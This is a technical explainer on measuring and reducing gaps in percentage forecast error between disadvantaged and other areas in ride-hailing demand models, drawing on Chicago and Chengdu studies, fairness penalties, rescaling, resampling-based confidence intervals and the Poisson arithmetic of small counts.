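Zheng and colleagues also use a version of the gap for a continuous trait, such as the percentage of Black residents, mainly as a penalty in training. They standardise the trait by subtracting its mean across all areas and dividing by its standard deviation. Then they multiply each area's standardised trait by its PE, sum the products over all areas and hours with demand, and take the absolute value.

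Dividing the signed sum by the number of terms gives roughly the covariance between trait and PE. It is positive when areas with more disadvantaged residents tend to have larger underestimates. If the trait is simply a label of 1 or 0, and the same areas have demand in every hour, the covariance is a fixed multiple of the MPE gap:

Covariance = √(p × (1 − p)) × MPE gap

Here p is the share of areas in the disadvantaged group. With two groups of equal size, the covariance is half the gap.

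With a real percentage the relationship breaks down. Consider four squares with these shares of disadvantaged residents:

| Disadvantaged residents | Distance from the mean of 50% | PE | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −50 | 0% | 0 |
| 40% | −10 | 0% | 0 |
| 60% | +10 | +50% | +500 |
| 100% | +50 | −10% | −500 |

The products add up to zero, so the covariance is zero. The square that is 100% disadvantaged lies five times as far from the mean as the one that is 60% disadvantaged, so its 10% surplus cancels the other's 50% shortage. With a cut-off at 50%, however, the disadvantaged group has an MPE of +20% and the advantaged group zero, a gap of 20 points. The covariance can also be positive when the gap is zero, as it is with PEs of −10% and +10% in the last two squares.

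The covariance avoids an arbitrary cut-off and uses mixed areas, but it only detects a straight-line relationship and is hard to interpret in terms of passengers. A scatter plot of PE against the trait would also show relationships that aren't straight lines, as well as differences between areas on the same side of the cut-off.

The version used in training is also only approximately a covariance, because squares without passengers are excluded after the trait has been standardised. Suppose two squares have a standardised trait of −1 and two have +1, and every forecast is 10% too low. The four products of trait and PE sum to zero. If one of the disadvantaged squares has no passengers that hour, the remaining products are −0.1, −0.1 and +0.1, which sum to −0.1 even though every PE is the same. Standardising the trait again among the squares with demand would fix this.

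### Whether a gap could be due to chance

Any forecast will have some gap between any two groups of areas, so a reader needs to know how large a gap could arise by chance. Zheng and colleagues averaged their results over three training runs and reported no confidence intervals. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) gives a simple rule. A model fails if the confidence interval for a group's disparity excludes zero, though calculating that interval correctly is difficult.

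The Chicago test period had 175 squares, 124 days and 16 hours a day, which makes up to about 347,000 PEs. These are far from independent; if they were independent, almost any gap would be statistically significant. When a storm arrives on a Friday evening, for example, forecasts may be too low across a whole side of the city for several hours, and the hundreds of resulting errors all reflect one storm. Zheng and colleagues measured how errors clustered on the map with Moran's I, which is near zero for a random pattern and approaches 1 when neighbours are very similar. It was 0.477 for their own network without the fairness penalty.

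Even a slight positive correlation between errors makes their average much more uncertain when there are many observations. If every pair among 1,000 errors has a correlation of 0.01, their average is as uncertain as the average of about 91 independent errors.

Many published tests ignore correlation between observations. Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, split records of released prisoners into 250 parts, calculated fairness measures on each part and compared the groups with t-tests. If ride-hailing data were split randomly in this way, neighbouring squares and consecutive hours would end up in different parts. The parts would be correlated, but the t-tests would treat them as independent, which would make the confidence intervals much too narrow.

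A better method is to resample whole blocks. The analyst divides the test period into blocks of consecutive days, such as weeks, and the city into districts of neighbouring areas, all large enough that errors in different blocks are nearly unrelated. The analyst then draws weeks and districts at random, with replacement, until there are as many of each as in the original data, and recalculates both group MPEs and the gap from the areas and hours drawn. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the confidence interval. Errors that occurred together stay together in every draw, so the method doesn't treat the many errors caused by one storm as independent.

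Suppose the gap averages 10 points over the 17 full weeks of the Chicago test period, with a standard deviation of 8 points between weeks. A confidence interval calculated from the 17 weekly gaps would then run from about 6 to 14 points. An interval that treated all 347,000 errors as independent could easily be well under one point wide.

Resampling only weeks shows whether the same neighbourhoods would probably be short again in a similar season. Resampling districts as well tests whether the gap is a pattern across disadvantaged areas or depends on one or two unusual districts, which is harder to answer because there are few districts to draw from. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) found that resampling works well for large groups but often gives intervals that are too narrow for small ones. That study dealt with yes-or-no predictions, but a city with six disadvantaged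 districts probably has the same problem, however many hours of data there are.

In *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, Jafta and colleagues tested how much clustering can mislead an audit by simulating cities of 800 residents in which yes-or-no decisions were fair but outcomes clustered geographically for legitimate reasons. A test that ignored the clustering flagged 15.9% of the fair systems, when it should have flagged 5%. Using a threshold from a different population flagged up to 21.0%. Calibrating the test for each city reduced the rate to between 3.4% and 6.2%, but also lowered the share of unfair systems detected from 27.4% to 22.4%. The paper builds on a measure from *B-Fair* (2026), which leaves data correlated in both space and time, such as trip data, to future work.

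These simulations also suggest that in any one city, regional differences unrelated to race or income will by chance partly match the map of race or income, and more data can't remove that overlap. Chicago's Black and low-income squares lie mostly on the south side, so anything else that makes the south side hard to forecast will produce a gap by race. An interval that excludes zero can show that the shortfall is persistent, which is what matters to someone waiting for a car, but it can't show that race or income caused it.

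Block resampling also leaves out the randomness of training. A neural network trained twice on the same data can produce different forecasts and a different gap. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), which evaluates fairness corrections in early warning systems, kept each method's learned parameters fixed during resampling and notes that its intervals therefore exclude variation from retraining. Keeping the parameters fixed is the right choice for a forecast already in use. To claim that one type of model has a smaller gap than another, a researcher should train each type several times and include the variation between runs in the interval.

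## Gaps measured in Chicago and Chengdu, and training to reduce them

The first MPE gaps come from Chicago, where Zheng and colleagues used ride-hailing trips from November 2018 to December 2019 and kept the last 124 days, roughly September to December 2019, for testing. More than half of residents were Black in 73 of the 175 one-kilometre squares, and the other 102 formed the comparison group. For income, they compared 90 squares where more than a quarter of residents had low incomes with the remaining 85. The hourly results below come from the journal article, whose numbers differ from the preprint's.

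### Chicago before any correction

Conv-LSTM, one of the networks compared, is a common design that treats demand as a series of maps. It detects patterns among neighbouring squares and carries information from hour to hour. On average, its forecasts were 27.5% below actual demand in Black squares (MPE 0.275) and 3.2% above it elsewhere (MPE −0.032), a gap of 0.306 when calculated from unrounded values.

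If demand were 100 trips in each group of squares and an operator divided 200 cars in proportion to forecasts with these average errors, the Black squares would get about 83 cars and the others about 117.

Zheng and colleagues also designed a network, SA-Net (socially-aware network), which combines ridership with socio-demographic data about each area. Its MAE was 2.3% lower than the best existing models', and its race gap was 0.224, about a quarter smaller than Conv-LSTM's. Giving a network information about residents therefore seems to help, but most of the gap remained.

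Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, found a similar pattern with a different network, STGCN, and a coarser map of 77 zones. STGCN forecast too few trips in the south of Chicago, where many residents belong to racial minorities, and too many in the centre. This confirmation is only partly independent, because four of the six researchers had worked on the earlier study and their data, from September to December 2019, covered almost the same months as the earlier test period.

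### Putting the gap into the training objective

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps to reduce a single number, the loss. If the loss measures only accuracy, nothing in training discourages the network from putting its underestimates in the same neighbourhoods. Zheng and colleagues therefore turned the cut-off-free version of the gap into a fairness penalty. They multiply it by a weight, λ, and add the result to the accuracy loss:

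Total loss = accuracy loss + λ × | sum of (standardised trait × PE) |

When λ is zero, training optimizes only for accuracy. A larger λ allows a greater loss of accuracy to bring the sum closer to zero.

An invented city has four squares, each with 10 trips. Two are disadvantaged, with a standardised trait of +1, and two are advantaged, with a trait of −1. The forecasts are 7 in the disadvantaged squares and 10 in the others. If the accuracy loss is the total absolute error, it is 6. The product of trait and PE is 0.3 in each disadvantaged square and 0 in the others, for a sum of 0.6. With a weight of 10, the penalty is also 6, and the total loss is 12.

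Raising the two low forecasts from 7 to 8 reduces both the accuracy loss and the penalty to 4, a change everyone would want. But the network may be unable to make it, for instance because demand in those squares is hard to predict from its data. It could instead lower the two correct forecasts from 10 to 9. The accuracy loss then rises to 8 and the penalty falls to 4, so the total stays at 12. With any weight above 10, this change reduces the total loss. Training would then reward the network for making forecasts worse in the advantaged squares without improving any in the disadvantaged squares.

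With a fixed fleet, the change would still shift some cars towards the disadvantaged squares. If each area instead got as many cars as its forecast demand, the only effect would be a new shortage.

Another weakness of the penalty is that it acts on a sum, so errors of opposite sign can cancel. Suppose three disadvantaged squares have 20, 20 and 2 trips, and forecasts of 10, 10 and 2. Their PEs are +50%, +50% and zero. If the network raises the third forecast from 2 to 4, that square's PE becomes −100% and the group's PEs sum to zero. This satisfies the penalty, but it sends two unneeded cars to the quiet square and still leaves 20 riders in the busy squares without a car. Correcting the forecasts for the busy squares would also satisfy the penalty and would improve accuracy, but the penalty itself is the same for both solutions.

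### What the penalty did in Chicago

With a weight of 10 on race, Conv-LSTM's race gap fell from 0.306 to 0.040, and SA-Net's fell from 0.224 to 0.074, the 67% reduction reported in the article's abstract. The MAE also fell slightly, so the fairer forecasts were no less accurate overall.

The penalty may make the network more accurate because it raises forecasts that were too low. Zhuang and colleagues, who saw accuracy and fairness improve together in several experiments, suggest another reason. A complex network can fit the data about equally well in many ways, some fairer than others, and the penalty steers training toward the fairer ones, which training on accuracy alone would not do. With only three training runs and no confidence intervals, a slight fall in MAE could also be chance.

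The penalty affected the gap more than the choice of network did. Conv-LSTM had the larger gap without the penalty but the smaller gap with it. An operator that already has a forecasting model might therefore get most of the benefit by changing the loss, without redesigning the model.

Increasing the weight doesn't reliably reduce the gap, however. SA-Net's gap was 0.066 at a weight of 5 and 0.074 at a weight of 10, though the difference of 0.008 could easily be variation between training runs. The gap also need not fall steadily, because the penalty acts on the covariance with a continuous trait during the training months, whereas the published gap compares two groups of squares in later months. An analyst therefore has to try several weights and measure the gap for each, preferably on data kept separate from the final test.

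A penalty on one trait also doesn't reliably close the gap in another. Zheng and colleagues found that penalising errors related to income did not consistently remove the race gap, even though Chicago's Black and low-income squares often overlap. Only 73 squares have a Black majority, so at least 17 of the 90 low-income squares don't, and a network can meet an income target by raising its forecasts in those squares.

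The invented squares below show how.

| Square | Low-income | Majority Black | PE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | +20% |
| 2 | yes | no | −20% |
| 3 | no | no | 0% |
| 4 | no | no | 0% |

Both income groups have an MPE of zero, so an income penalty would have no gap to correct. The one Black square has an MPE of +20% and the other three average about −7%, so the race gap is about 27 percentage points. Guarding against gaps in both traits would require a penalty for each, and probably one for their combination.

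### Chengdu's smaller and less certain result

*Predicting Ride-Hailing Demand with Consideration of Social Equity* applied the same kind of penalty to more than 6.1 million DiDi orders from November 2016. It covered 162 "streets", small administrative districts in central Chengdu, and sorted them by access. Its network, SGC-LSTM, links streets that are next to each other or have similar land use, resident ages or past demand. The network also uses the weather and whether the day is a working day.

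The best competing network, GCN-LSTM IV, used the same kinds of data without the penalty. Its absolute gap was 0.031, compared with 0.027 for SGC-LSTM. The study describes this as a 12.9% improvement in fairness, which is the relative reduction. The absolute reduction is 0.4 percentage points, or about a fifth of an order per street per hour at the average demand of about 52.

| Network | Penalty weight | MAE | Low-access MPE | High-access MPE | Absolute gap |
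|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN-LSTM IV | none | 9.671 | +0.015 | −0.016 | 0.031 |
| SGC-LSTM | 10 | 10.560 | −0.219 | −0.049 | 0.171 |
| SGC-LSTM | 20 | 8.809 | ±0.021 | ∓0.006 | 0.027 |
| SGC-LSTM | 30 | 9.416 | −0.066 | −0.009 | 0.058 |
| SGC-LSTM | 40 | 11.057 | −0.358 | −0.056 | 0.302 |

SGC-LSTM had a smaller gap than the unpenalised network only at a weight of 20, and that difference of 0.004 is hard to take seriously when raising the weight from 30 to 40 changed the gap by 0.244. At the other three weights its gap was larger, and at 40 it was almost ten times as large. The study describes raising the weight from 0 to 40 but reports no result for SGC-LSTM at zero, which would have been the most direct test of what the penalty contributed.

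Better inputs seem to have reduced the gap much more than the fairness penalty did. The simplest version of GCN-LSTM, which linked only adjacent streets, had a gap of 2.230. Adding the other links between streets reduced it to 0.603, and adding weather and time data reduced it to 0.031, all without the penalty.

The signs for a weight of 20 are uncertain because the study reports them inconsistently. Its comparison of networks gives −0.021 for low-access streets and +0.006 for high-access streets. If these signs are right, the penalty reversed the gap, and low-access streets went from slightly underestimated to slightly overestimated. But its comparison of weights lists the same model with +0.021 and −0.006, which would mean that low-access streets were still underestimated, by a little more than before.

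Other parts of the study don't settle the question. Its discussion fits the first set of signs, since it describes the model as "sacrificing" some demand in high-access streets to serve the low-access ones. The model's overall MPE of +0.003 fits the second set, because averaging the group figures over 60 low-access and 102 high-access streets gives +0.004 with those signs and −0.004 with the first. But the overall figures aren't reliable either. For one version of GCN-LSTM, the overall MPE is −0.067, which can't be an average of the two group figures, +0.565 and −0.038, because it is lower than both.

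Some of the MPEs are also too large for the formula that the study gives. A PE can't exceed +1 unless the forecast is negative, but the table gives a simple moving average an MPE of 2.444 in low-access streets and 5.032 in high-access ones. ARIMA, a standard statistical method for time series, has an MPE of 1.033 in high-access streets. ARIMA can produce negative forecasts, which would explain its MPE, but a moving average of past orders can't be negative.

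The figures may be percentages, so that 5.032 means 5.032%. The gap would then have fallen from 0.031 to 0.027 percentage points, a change no passenger would notice. Alternatively, the calculation may have divided by the forecast instead of actual demand, or it may have subtracted the other way round for these methods, which would mean they overestimated demand. The Chengdu results show that researchers can apply the penalty to a different city and a different trait, but they are weak evidence that it helped there.

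### Other ways to penalise uneven errors

Searches in December 2026 found no study from 2025 or 2026 that reports an MPE gap. Recent work on fair demand forecasts has used other measures. *FairDRL-ST* and *Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* compare forecast demand per resident, and Zhuang and colleagues correlate signed errors, measured in trips, with each zone's racial make-up.

Zhuang and colleagues wanted a method that needs no demographic data in training, because privacy rules and other regulations often prevent the use of such data. Their method penalises similar errors in neighbouring zones. In a segregated city, breaking up geographic clusters of errors should also weaken the link between errors and race. They tested this with an index that combines the errors' correlations with the Black and white shares of the population. The index fell in all 12 of their experiments, by 47%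 on average, while MAE rose by 7%. The loss of accuracy varied widely. In one version of STGCN, the index fell by 83% but MAE rose by 34%.

This index can't show whether a penalty has overshot. If errors have a correlation of +0.3 with the Black share and −0.3 with the white share, the index is 0.3. If the two correlations swap, so that the model now underestimates demand in white areas instead, the index is still 0.3.

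Guo and colleagues tried a different penalty on five months of ride-hailing data from 2019 for Manhattan's 63 taxi zones. It adds to the loss only when a forecast is too high. They judged fairness by the variance of percentage errors between zones. At a penalty weight of 0.09, this variance fell from 8.0 to 5.0, and MAE rose only from 3.13 to 3.22 trips. But the average forecast went from 0.2 trips too low to 1.2 trips too low per zone in each five-minute interval. Overestimates can produce much larger percentage errors than underestimates, so forecasting lower makes the errors more alike.

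The MPE gap has the same vulnerability. A group's MPE equals 1 minus its average ratio of forecast to actual demand, so the gap is the difference between two average ratios. Halving every forecast would therefore halve the gap, from 0.306 to about 0.153 for Conv-LSTM in Chicago. Forecasting zero everywhere would eliminate it. The accuracy part of the loss normally prevents this during training, but the vulnerability is another reason to publish the group MPEs, which would rise towards 1 as forecasts shrank towards zero.

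### Rescaling the forecasts of each group

An operator can also leave the network alone and correct its output. If a group's forecasts average 72.5% of actual demand, dividing them all by 0.725 brings the average ratio to 1 and the MPE to zero. The correction factor is

Factor = 1 ÷ (1 − MPE)

For Conv-LSTM in Chicago, this means multiplying every forecast in the Black squares by 1.38 and those in the others by 0.97. On the data used to calculate the factors, both MPEs become zero, and so does the gap. The operator doesn't need to retrain the model, and anyone can see what the operator changed.

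The result is weaker within each group, because the same factor applies to squares with very different errors. Suppose a group has a quiet square with 2 trips and a forecast of 1, and a busy square with 20 trips and a forecast of 20. The group's MPE is +25%, so the factor is 1.33.

| | Actual trips | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet square | 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Busy square | 20 | 20 | 26.67 |
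| Total | 22 | 21 | 28 |
| Group MPE | | +25% | 0% |
| MAE | | 0.5 | 3.67 |

The forecast for the quiet square is still a third below its demand, and the busy square, whose forecast was correct before, now has almost seven cars too many. The MPE is zero because the two squares' percentage errors are now equal and opposite.

Using the totals instead would give a factor of 22 ÷ 21, or 1.05. This barely changes the forecast for the busy square, but it only lowers the group's MPE to about 21%. The analyst must then choose whether the correction should balance the average square or the total number of trips. If the two options give very different factors, as they do here, the error probably depends on how busy a square is, and a single factor for the whole group is the wrong correction.

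Overlapping groups are harder to correct. In Chicago, a factor for Black squares would also change the MPE of low-income squares, and correcting that would change the MPE of Black squares again. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024), a paper about estimating how far to trust the answers of language models, describes a general solution, which is to fit a linear regression that takes the original prediction and a yes-or-no label for each group as inputs. The corrected predictions have a mean error of zero in every group at once.

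In trip forecasting, this would balance errors counted in trips. To balance percentage errors, the analyst can divide each squared error by actual demand before fitting the regression, leaving out hours with no trips. The best fit then has an average PE of zero in each group. Some corrected forecasts may be negative, and resetting them to zero will slightly upset the balance.

Any such correction works only if the future resembles the past. If the average ratio in Chicago's Black squares rose from 0.725 to 0.80 after the operator had fixed the factor at 1.38, the corrected forecasts would be about 10% too high. Recalculating the factor regularly would limit this error. A bigger obstacle may be legal or political, because the operator has to treat areas differently by the race or income of their residents in every forecast. A penalty uses that information only during training, unless the network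 also takes it as an input, as SA-Net does.

*Toward Equitable Low-Carbon Mobility* adjusts the decision made after the forecast. Its method ranks possible sites for new bike-share stations by forecast demand and adds a fixed bonus to every site in an area with below-median income. The advantage is that the forecast remains an estimate of demand, and the bonus is openly a policy choice. The equivalent in ride-hailing would be to send extra cars to certain areas without inflating the demand forecasts for those areas.

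Rescaling takes little computation, so it makes a good baseline. A fairness penalty can in principle do better because the network can raise forecasts for only some squares or correct only the morning forecasts. A study that proposes a penalty should show that it produces a smaller gap than rescaling with two factors, or the same gap with smaller errors.

### Setting a limit on the disparity

With a penalty, the operator chooses a weight and finds out afterwards how large the gap is. An alternative is to choose the largest acceptable gap and look for the most accurate forecast that respects it:

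Minimise the accuracy loss, subject to |MPE gap| ≤ 0.05

*Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares methods for training networks under limits of this kind. It deals with predicting categories, and cautions that the usual fairness criteria can't all be minimised at once. Meeting them also involves a trade-off with accuracy. A limit of 0.05 is easier to explain to a city council than a weight of 10. It also transfers better between models, because the effect of a weight depends on the units and size of the accuracy loss. But training can only enforce the limit on past data, so next month's gap may still exceed it.

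Zhiwei Chen of Drexel University and Yufei Xu and Srinivas Peeta of Georgia Tech developed a method that limits the difference between groups after training. *Deep learning-based travel choice prediction with provable and adaptable fairness guarantees* (2025) applies it to predicting choices such as whether a person will drive or take public transport. A network first estimates a probability for each person. Normally a single threshold turns these probabilities into predictions. For example, everyone above 50% might be predicted to take public transport. The method instead gives each group its own threshold and searches for the set of thresholds with the best overall accuracy among those that pass a statistical test of the difference between groups.

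The search is difficult because every change of threshold flips some predictions, which affects both accuracy and the test. The researchers proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. They split it into smaller problems and developed an exact method and a faster approximate one. Drexel University's *Ethical AI Aims to Make Transportation Planning Work for Every Community* describes tests on the National Household Travel Survey in which the method substantially reduced group differences in accuracy, precision and recall while overall performance stayed strong.

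The university's summary also describes the fairness test as part of the model. Chen was more specific in an interview for Drexel News Blog's *Making Sure the AI Guiding Transportation Planning Doesn't Leave Some Riders Stranded* (2025), calling the method a "fairness layer" that agencies can add to a finished deep learning model, provided the model sorts cases into categories. The method is therefore closer to rescaling by group than to the Chicago penalty, but it adds a stated tolerance and a test.

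The metric a tolerance applies to matters as much as the tolerance's size. Suppose two groups each have 50 bus riders and 50 drivers, and the model misclassifies 20 people in each group. In the first group, they are all bus riders whom it predicts will drive, and in the second, they are all drivers whom it predicts will take the bus. Accuracy is 80% in both groups, which satisfies any limit on the difference in accuracy, but the model predicts 30 bus riders in the first group and 70 in the second. A limit on the difference in recall, the share of actual bus riders whom the model identifies, would detect this, because recall is 60% in the first group and 100% in the second.

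Trip counts have no threshold to adjust, but an operator could apply the same idea to scaling factors. For Conv-LSTM in Chicago, multiplying the forecasts in Black squares by about 1.35 and leaving the rest unchanged would have cut the gap to 5 percentage points. The statistical test would have to account for errors that cluster in space and time, which is harder with hourly trip counts than with a survey of separate households. Chen thinks the framework could support travel demand forecasting, but as of October 2025 no transport agency had formally adopted it.

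## Why the score depends on how much demand an area has

Fairness penalties and scaling factors both push the MPE towards zero, on the assumption that an unbiased forecast would have an MPE of zero. That assumption often fails in areas with few trips. A forecast can match average demand exactly and still have an MPE far above or below zero, depending on how busy the area is.

### What a correct forecast scores

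Nobody can know exactly how many trips will start in a square in the next hour. At best, a forecaster can know the mean, which is the average number of trips over many similar hours. From here on, a "correct forecast" means one that equals this mean.

The Poisson distribution is the simplest description of how counts scatter around their mean. It applies when many people each have a small chance of making a trip and decide independently. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, derive it this way for a supermarket with more than 100 customers a day, each with less than a 5% chance of buying a given item. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so the standard deviation is about 1.4 trips (71% of the mean) in the quiet square, where the mean is 2, and about 7 trips (14%) in the busy one, where the mean is 50.

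Here is how a constant forecast of 2 scores in a square that averages 2 trips an hour:

| Actual trips | Share of hours | PE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.5% | none |
| 1 | 27.1% | −100% |
| 2 | 27.1% | 0% |
| 3 | 18.0% | +33% |
| 4 | 9.0% | +50% |
| 5 or more | 5.3% | +60% or more |

The hours with a single trip lower the average percentage error by more than the busier hours raise it, so the MPE is −0.15. A reader could conclude from this that the forecast was too high, although it was exactly right on average.

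The same calculation works for any mean. If Y is the number of trips and μ is its mean, a correct forecast has a PE of (Y − μ) ÷ Y, or 1 − μ/Y. Averaging over the hours with at least one trip gives

Expected MPE = 1 − μ × E[1/Y given Y ≥ 1]

where E stands for the long-run average. The table gives the result for six levels of demand and splits it into two effects, which may not add up exactly because of rounding. These figures, and the other Poisson results below, are original calculations and don't come from the Chicago study.

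| Mean trips per hour | Effect of dropping empty hours | Effect of dividing by actual trips | Expected MPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.61 | −0.05 | +0.56 |
| 1 | +0.37 | −0.13 | +0.23 |
| 2 | +0.14 | −0.29 | −0.15 |
| 5 | +0.01 | −0.30 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 0.00 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| 50 | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.02 |

Dropping the empty hours raises the score because the remaining hours are busier than average. In a square with a mean of 1 trip per hour, about 37% of hours have no trips and the rest average 1.58, so a forecast of 1 is 37% below the average of the remaining hours. The upward effect equals the share of empty hours at every mean.

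*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) describes the underlying problem for shop sales: selecting cases by their outcome, such as by dropping cases with zero demand, makes a good forecast look biased.

Dividing by actual trips lowers the score because a shortfall in demand produces a larger percentage error than an equal excess. This effect is strongest in squares with moderate demand. It is weak in very quiet squares, where nearly all the remaining hours have exactly one trip, and in very busy ones, where counts vary little relative to their mean.

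The two effects cancel at a mean of about 1.5 trips. The expected MPE is lowest, at −0.32, when the mean is a little under 4, and rises slowly towards zero as the mean increases further.

### A gap between groups without a biased forecast

If the disadvantaged squares average 1 trip an hour and the advantaged squares average 5, correct forecasts give MPEs of +0.23 and −0.29. The gap is +0.52, well above the hourly race gap of 0.306 that Zheng and colleagues measured for Conv-LSTM in Chicago. If the two averages are swapped, the gap is −0.52. With averages of 2 and 10, the gap is close to zero, although one group still has five times the demand of the other. Knowing that demand differs between the groups therefore isn't enough to predict the size of the distortion.

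The distortion can also hide a real bias. In squares that average 5 trips, a forecast that is always 22% below that average has an expected MPE of zero.

Scaling a group's forecasts to bring its MPE to zero can make correct forecasts wrong. It would raise them by 30% where mean demand is 1 and cut them by 22% where it is 5. A fairness penalty acts on the same percentage errors, so if the quieter squares are the disadvantaged ones, it also pushes forecasts up in those squares and down in the busier ones.

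Retailers have a similar problem with unsigned errors. Tichy and colleagues used sales data from the M5 forecasting competition to construct artificial forecasts that were equally good in every department. Total absolute error was 37% of sales in a food department, where each product sold about 2.5 units a day per store, and 77% in a hobby department, where each product sold about 0.3. But the food department had the larger mean absolute error, at 0.90 units against 0.24. A manager could have concluded from the same forecasts that either department needed attention, a mistake Tichy and colleagues call the naïve scaling trap.

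Real counts usually vary more than the Poisson distribution allows. Tichy and colleagues give two reasons: forecasters never know all the factors behind demand, and some customers buy several units at once. Kolassa (2016), in *Assessing predictive count data distributions*, tried Poisson regression on 1,000 daily sales series from each of two European retailers and found that it missed this extra variation. Ride demand probably has it too, because a concert or a sudden shower sends many people looking for a car at once, so their decisions aren't independent.

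Extra variation can make the distortion much larger. Suppose a square has a mean of 5 in half of its hours and 15 in the other half, and nothing in the data indicates which is coming. The best constant forecast is still 10, but its expected MPE is about −0.65 instead of −0.13. The Poisson figures are therefore a guide to the direction and rough size of the effect, but they aren't exact corrections for a real city.

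### How a percentage loss changes the forecast

So far the forecast has been correct and only the score has been misleading. But if the developer uses percentage errors in training, they can make the forecast itself wrong.

A network outputs one number for an uncertain count, and training favours the number with the lowest average loss. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, derived this number for the common losses. It is the mean under squared error and the median under absolute error. Under absolute percentage error, it is the median after each possible outcome is weighted in inverse proportion to its size, which is lower than the ordinary median. Kolassa used the general principle as the title of a commentary on another forecasting competition, *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure* (2020).

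The best forecast can differ greatly depending on the error measure. Kolassa's *Shortcomings of the MAPE* gives the example of a skewed distribution with a mean of about 4.5. For this distribution, a forecast of 2.7 minimises the expected absolute error, while a forecast of 1.0 minimises the expected absolute percentage error.

For squared percentage error, the best forecast is

E[1/Y] ÷ E[1/Y²]

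a result that Gneiting credits to Park and Stefanski (1998). The squared percentage error is the squared error divided by the square of actual demand. An hour with 1 trip therefore has 16 times the weight of an hour with 4 trips, and the best forecast moves towards the low counts. For Poisson demand with a mean of 2, leaving out empty hours, it is 1.36, or 32% too low.

The accuracy loss in the Chicago article, as written, is the squared error plus 10 times the squared percentage error. If the squared error covers all hours and the percentage error only those with trips, the forecast that minimises this loss is

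(E[Y] + 10 × E[1/Y]) ÷ (1 + 10 × E[1/Y²])

where empty hours add nothing to the averages of 1/Y and 1/Y². The table shows what a network would forecast if it knew the distribution of demand perfectly and minimised each loss exactly.

| Mean trips per hour | Best forecast, squared percentage error alone | Best forecast, Chicago loss | Expected MPE with the Chicago loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.07 | 0.93 | +0.18 |
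| 1 | 1.15 | 1.12 | +0.14 |
| 2 | 1.36 | 1.50 | +0.14 |
| 5 | 2.66 | 3.85 | +0.01 |
| 10 | 7.38 | 9.65 | −0.09 |
| 50 | 47.93 | 49.99 | −0.02 |

With the Chicago loss, a perfectly informed network would forecast 25% too few trips in a square that averages 2 an hour, and almost exactly the right number in one that averages 50. This is because the squared errors in trips are large enough to outweigh the percentage term in busy squares, but not in quiet ones, where the percentage term dominates.

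Below a mean of about 1.2 trips, the loss pushes forecasts up instead of down. The percentage term leaves out empty hours, so the loss does less to push forecasts below 1. At a mean of 0.5, the network's forecast is 87% too high, yet the expected MPE is +0.18, which would normally indicate underestimation. At a mean of 5, the forecast is 23% too low, but the MPE is close to zero. The MPE is therefore a poor measure of the bias this loss creates.

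Blue Yonder's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error Has Served Its Duty and Should Now Retire* shows the same reversal in an imaginary supermarket that orders whatever quantity minimises the MAPE. The supermarket stocks 1 unit a day of an item that sells once every 10 days, and 9 units of an item that sells 10 a day. If demand varies moderately more than Poisson, the order for the item that sells 10 a day falls from 9 to 6, and the order for an item that sells 100 a day falls from 99 to 72. If ride demand also varies more than Poisson, the Chicago loss may lower forecasts by more than the table shows.

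Zheng and colleagues' objection to errors counted in trips suggests a different explanation. Getting quiet squares right does little to reduce such errors, so a network trained on them does badly there. A percentage term should help, since it gives small misses in quiet squares more weight. But giving percentage errors more weight also strengthens the pull towards low forecasts wherever the mean is between about 1 and 10, so the term may cause part of the underestimation in quiet areas.

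This effect's share of the Chicago gap depends on how busy the two groups of squares were. If the Black squares averaged 2 trips an hour and the others 50, the loss alone would produce a gap of about +0.16, roughly half of what Conv-LSTM showed. Correct forecasts would produce a gap of −0.13 in the same squares. Real groups contain a wide range of squares, and a real network is not given the distribution of demand, so this example is only an indication that the effect is large enough to matter.

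A direct test would be to retrain Conv-LSTM on squared error alone, which is minimized by forecasting the mean at any level of demand, and see whether its forecasts in Black squares rise. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) recommends first establishing whether the decision requires a mean, a median or something else, and then choosing a loss that produces it. An operator who wants the average number of cars to match the average number of passengers needs the mean.

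### Chicago in half-hour intervals

Shortening the interval reduces the count in every square without changing anyone's travel. Zheng and colleagues also ran their comparison on half-hour intervals, using the same trips. The table below gives Conv-LSTM's results without the fairness penalty. In the half-hour column, the MPE for the other squares is the difference between the figures above and below it.

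| | One-hour intervals | Half-hour intervals |
|---|---|---|
| MPE, Black squares | +0.275 | +0.422 |
| MPE, other squares | −0.032 | about +0.05 |
| Race gap | 0.306 | 0.373 |

A shorter interval can raise the score by itself, so a higher score for half-hour forecasts is not enough to show that they are less fair to Black neighbourhoods. Suppose an hour has 2 trips and a forecast of 2, which is split into 1 for each half. If each half-hour has one trip, both PEs are zero. If both trips fall in the same half-hour, its PE is +50%, and the analyst drops the empty half. The forecast for the hour was exact in both cases, and no split of the trips gives a negative PE.

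In busier squares, splitting can lower the score. An hour with 10 trips and a forecast of 10 might split into halves with 2 and 8 trips, each with a forecast of 5. The percentage errors are −150% and +37.5%, which average about −56%.

In the Poisson calculation, lower demand can raise or lower the expected MPE of a correct forecast. The MPE rises from −0.15 to +0.23 when the mean falls from 2 trips to 1, but drops from −0.13 to −0.29 when the mean falls from 10 to 5. For the forecasts that minimise the Chicago loss, the fall from 2 to 1 hardly changes the MPE, and the fall from 10 to 5 raises it by 0.10. The higher scores in Chicago are therefore consistent with the arithmetic of small counts, particularly if many of the Black squares had few trips.

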